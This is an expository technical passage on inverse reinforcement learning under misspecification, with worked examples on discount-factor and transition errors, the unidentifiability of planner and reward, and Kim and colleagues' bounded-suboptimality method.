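Each of the efficient methods infers a reward by inverting an assumed model of the expert's behaviour. If the expert follows a different model, the method often returns a reward anyway, and the mistake can't be seen in the output. Even with the right kind of model, a wrong discount factor or temperature can change the recovered reward considerably.

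For the expert who moves to B, or stays there, 80% of the time, the two action values in each state differ by $\log 4$, or 1.39, at temperature 1. The percentages determine only this gap. They don't show how much of it comes from the immediate rewards and how much from the discounted value of the states the actions lead to. The table shows what an observer infers from the percentages under three assumptions about the reward.

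| Assumption | Inferred quantity | Formula | $\gamma = 0.5$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-only reward | Extra reward for being in B | $(\log 4)/\gamma$ | 2.77 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| Staying earns 0 | Reward for switching out of A | $(\log 4)/(1-\gamma)$ | 2.77 | 13.9 | 139 |
| Switching earns 0 | Reward for staying in B | $(\log 4)/(1+\gamma)$ | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

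Doubling the temperature doubles every entry. The preference in each row keeps its direction, so the best plan in this environment doesn't change. But the strength of the preference matters when the observer compares it with something else. For example, with a state-only reward, the expert would give up 2 units of reward to spend one step in B if the discount factor is 0.5, but not if it is 0.9.

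### Estimating the discount factor too

Observers rarely know how patient an expert is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that published estimates of how strongly people discount the future cover a fairly wide range. An obvious remedy is to infer the discount factor along with the reward, from

$$\lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) - \nu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nu(s').$$

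The equation is linear in $r$ and $\nu$ when $\gamma$ is known. If $\gamma$ is unknown, the last term is a product of two unknowns, so the problem is no longer linear and generally not convex.

Searching for one unknown discount factor takes little computation. The observer can try 99 values between 0.01 and 0.99, solve a least-squares problem for each, and keep the best fit. If three experts share a reward but have separate discount factors, the same grid has almost a million combinations.

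A more serious difficulty is that the behaviour may contain no information about $\gamma$. For a state-only reward, write $\tilde\nu$ for the product $\gamma\nu$, which the log-odds determine up to a constant when the rank condition holds. Then, for any fixed action $b$,

$$R(s) = \lambda \log \pi(b \mid s) + \frac{\tilde\nu(s)}{\gamma} - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,b)\,\tilde\nu(s')$$

fits the expert equally well at every discount factor between 0 and 1. More data from the same environment can't help.

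To infer the discount factor, economists assume that some change affects the expert's future prospects but not the immediate reward. Suppose the same prize is sometimes one step away and sometimes two, and the alternative is worth nothing. If the log-odds of going for the prize are 2 and 1.8 respectively, the discount factor is 1.8/2 = 0.9 and the prize is worth 2/0.9 ≈ 2.22. Jaap Abbring and Øystein Daljord proved in 2020 that each restriction of this kind gives an equation in which the discount factor is the only unknown. The equation has finitely many solutions, but sometimes more than one. Similarly, an option that gives a reward of 1 after one step and −1 after two is worth $\gamma - \gamma^2$, so log-odds of 0.21 in its favour fit only the discount factors 0.3 and 0.7.

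### Which errors are harmless

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a general definition of robustness. Let $f$ be the assumed behaviour model, which turns a reward into a policy, and let $g$ be the rule the expert follows. The observer sees $g(R^*)$, where $R^*$ is the true reward, and returns some reward $R$ with $f(R) = g(R^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if every such $R$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that all rewards that fit the observed policy be equivalent when $f$ is correct, and that $g$ never produce a policy that $f$ rules out.

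They count two rewards as equivalent if the rewards have the same optimal policies or, under a stronger standard, if the rewards rank all policies in the same order. Two rewards meet the stronger standard exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and changes that don't affect the expected reward over the next state.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the whole ranking |
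|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Softmax over optimal action values | Any, if the expert takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | A wrong temperature only |
| Soft-optimal | Some, with no simple description | A wrong temperature only |

The result in the first row is less serious than it looks. An observer who assumes optimality takes the expert's actions to be the best ones, so the observer is wrong about what is best whenever they are not. The softmax model identifies the best action as long as the expert chooses it more often than any other. It therefore still finds the best actions when the expert is careful in some states and careless in others, although it will misestimate how much worse the other actions are.

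Inference that assumes a softmax over $Q^*$ fails when the expert is soft-optimal. Suppose one door leads to a room with a single action worth 1, another leads to a room with ten actions worth 0 each, and the run ends after the expert takes one action in the room. At temperature 1 and a discount factor of 1/2, a soft-optimal expert picks the second door 66% of the time, because the choice among ten actions carries an entropy bonus of $\log 10$, or about 2.3. An observer who assumes a softmax over $Q^*$ would wrongly conclude that the second room contains the better reward.

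### How a small error can do great damage

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate's later paper shows that even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a reward with similar optimal policies. They had presumed otherwise in the 2022 paper.

It measures the distance between two rewards by removing everything that shaping and averaging over next states can change, rescaling what remains to length 1, and taking half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 for rewards that rank all policies the same way, 1 for rewards that rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, which are nearly at right angles. A model is $\epsilon$-robust if the recovered reward always lies within $\epsilon$ of the true one. Skalse and Abate prove that a model with any error in the discount factor cannot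 be $\epsilon$-robust for any $\epsilon$ below 0.5, unless actions have no effect on what happens next.

In the two-state example, suppose the true discount factor is 0.5 but the observer assumes 0.51. The observer will accept any reward of the form $\log \pi(a \mid s) + \nu(s) - 0.51\,\nu(s')$, including the one with $\nu(A) = 0$ and $\nu(B) = 1000$. At the true discount factor, the large terms no longer cancel, which leaves a penalty of $0.01 \times 1000 = 10$ for every step that ends in B. The best plan is then to leave B and stay in A, although the expert clearly favours B.

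The damage requires a potential about a hundred times larger than the expert's preferences, because the discount error is a hundredth. The theorem is about the worst reward that fits, and a sensible selection rule need not pick it. If the reward is state-only and the rank condition holds, the formula with $\tilde\nu/\gamma$ changes smoothly with $\gamma$, so a small error in $\gamma$ causes a small error in the reward. The formula for the centroid for a soft-optimal expert, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, uses neither the discount factor nor the transition probabilities. The centroid differs from the true reward only by scaling and by shaping under the true discount factor and transition probabilities, so it ranks policies correctly in the original environment even if the observer is wrong about both.

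Wrong transitions are just as harmful when the reward depends on where the agent lands. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent moves on a grid that wraps around at the edges. The observer thinks the grid is slippery, so that a move to the right goes straight or along either diagonal with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for any step to the right, and another gives −1 for a straight step right and 2 for a diagonal one. Steps to the left get the same values with opposite signs. On the slippery grid, both rewards average 1 for a move right and −1 for a move left, so the observer can't tell them apart. If moves are in fact exact, the second reward sends the agent left, while the first sends it right.

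A further theorem shows that a small error in the observed policy can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. An expert who chooses B 50.1% of the time has a state-only preference of 0.008 for B, and one who chooses it 49.9% of the time has the same preference for A. The two policies are almost identical, but the distance between the rewards is 1. No continuous behaviour model avoids this, and requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because shaping terms can make up the size. In practice this result is less worrying than the other two. If the temperature is right, an observer who mistakes the sign of a nearly indifferent expert's preference loses very little in the expert's own units. The distance doesn't reflect how small this loss is, because it rescales every reward to the same length.

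### If the planning procedure is unknown as well

People's mistakes are often systematic, so a better noise model may not be enough. One could try to infer the mistakes together with the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is a reward and $p$ is a planner that turns any reward into a policy. A pair fits if $p(R)$ is the observed policy.

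Without further assumptions, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from it. Whatever the observer then does, its regret under at least one of these rewards is at least half the maximum possible. Observing the expert in more environments doesn't help, because an agent that wants B and plans well behaves in every environment exactly like one that wants to avoid B and always picks the worst plan for its own aims.

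The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, meaning the pair that the shortest computer program can produce. But three useless pairs are very simple:

- a planner that ignores the reward and follows the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with the imitation reward;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of the imitation reward.

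A program for any of these pairs needs to contain little more than the policy itself. No pair that fits can be much simpler, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. The second pair treats every choice the person makes as perfect. Armstrong said in a talk that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be things like "humans are fully rational".

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a pair most people would find reasonable is considerably more complex, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair must specify how much of each price was error. Such judgements differ between cultures, and people even disagree with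 their own earlier answers, so the policy alone seems unlikely to settle them.

Critics reply that this last step is unproved. If brains produce behaviour by planning for goals, the reasonable pair may be complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. They add that the argument would also count against physics. One can "explain" the history of the universe with empty initial conditions and a law that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding physical laws.

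The comparison with physics is imperfect, because someone who knows a person's whole policy has nothing left to predict and still doesn't know which choices were mistakes. But the critics are right about the gap in the proof, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim only as a conjecture. Their argument about signs is stronger. Reversing both the planner and the reward leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. Simplicity can hardly determine which version is the reversed one, since control engineers routinely write planners that minimise costs.

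An observer can rule out the reversed pair by assuming that people mostly pursue what they want, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call normative. Another normative assumption is that people make the same kinds of mistakes across tasks, which lets the observer learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known and apply it to others.

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital, Paul Christiano had posed a version of the problem in which the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers it wide open. Unlimited computing power would reveal the reward at once in Kosoy's encryption example, but it wouldn't help here.

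A more accurate model of the person doesn't help either, because a machine that follows even a perfect model of the 80% expert copies the expert's mistakes. To do better, the machine needs to know which choices to discard, so Christiano calls the model of errors "the main affair". Ordinary machine learning rewards accurate prediction, which doesn't teach the machine to separate good decisions from bad ones. Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company.

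### Experts with a known margin of error

An observer may know roughly how good an expert is without knowing what kind of mistakes it makes. Kim and colleagues build their method on this. They take several demonstrators, none of whom needs to be optimal, and assume an upper bound $\epsilon_k$ on how far each one falls short under the true reward. Let $d_k(s,a)$ be the share of discounted time that demonstrator $k$ spends on each state and action, and $\alpha(s)$ the probability of starting in $s$. A reward fits if some function $V$ satisfies

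$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \alpha(s)V(s) - \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d_k(s,a) \le \epsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

$$V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

All of this is linear in $r$ and $V$. With rewards that are non-negative and sum to one, the result is a linear programme with $nm + n$ unknowns, so the problem can still be solved in polynomial time when we allow for imperfect experts.

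The inferred reward now depends on the declared bounds instead of the behaviour model. Suppose the 80% expert starts in A and the reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. The expert's discounted total falls 0.2 short of the best possible if B is the good state, and 0.8 short if A is. A bound of 0.3 on this shortfall therefore implies that the expert prefers B. A bound of 0.9 allows either preference, and a bound of 0.1 rules out both of these rewards, leaving only rewards that barely distinguish the two states.

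A constant reward always fits, so the method also needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Kim and colleagues choose the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a baseline policy assumed to be much worse, such as acting at random. In the example, a random agent spends less time in B than the expert, so this rule gives a reward that favours B even when the bound is 0.9. Assuming that the expert does better than chance therefore determines the reward's sign, which a preference for simple rewards could not do.

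Imperfect experts can supply information that an optimal expert can't. Riccardo Poiani and colleagues showed in 2024 that observing them alongside an optimal expert shrinks the feasible set. For example, an optimal expert who goes to B and stays there doesn't show how much better B is than A, but if the 80% expert is known to lose at most 0.1, the difference can't exceed 0.5.

Kim and colleagues do not assume an optimal expert. They prove two recovery results that hold if the demonstrators' declared bounds are true. In the first, the set of fitting rewards is nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their bounds are small. The second does not need any demonstrator to be close to optimal, as long as every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by some demonstrator's bound. This can happen when each demonstrator is good at a different part of the task.

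They tested the second case on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. The score measures how far truly optimal behaviour falls short of optimal under the recovered reward, so lower is better. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the score fell from 0.389 to 0.043. For a maximum-entropy method, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. That method fits the pooled behaviour, in which nearly everyone ignores any given portal, so it interprets not knowing how to use a portal as a preference for not using it.

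A similar test used a small language model and demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scores were higher for the correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than guessing.

In both tests, the experimenters built the demonstrators themselves and knew what each one was missing. When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, which requires an independent way to judge performance. The version for language models replaces the constraints with penalties on a neural network's errors. Kim and colleagues don't prove that its training converges, so the polynomial-time guarantee covers only the tabular case.
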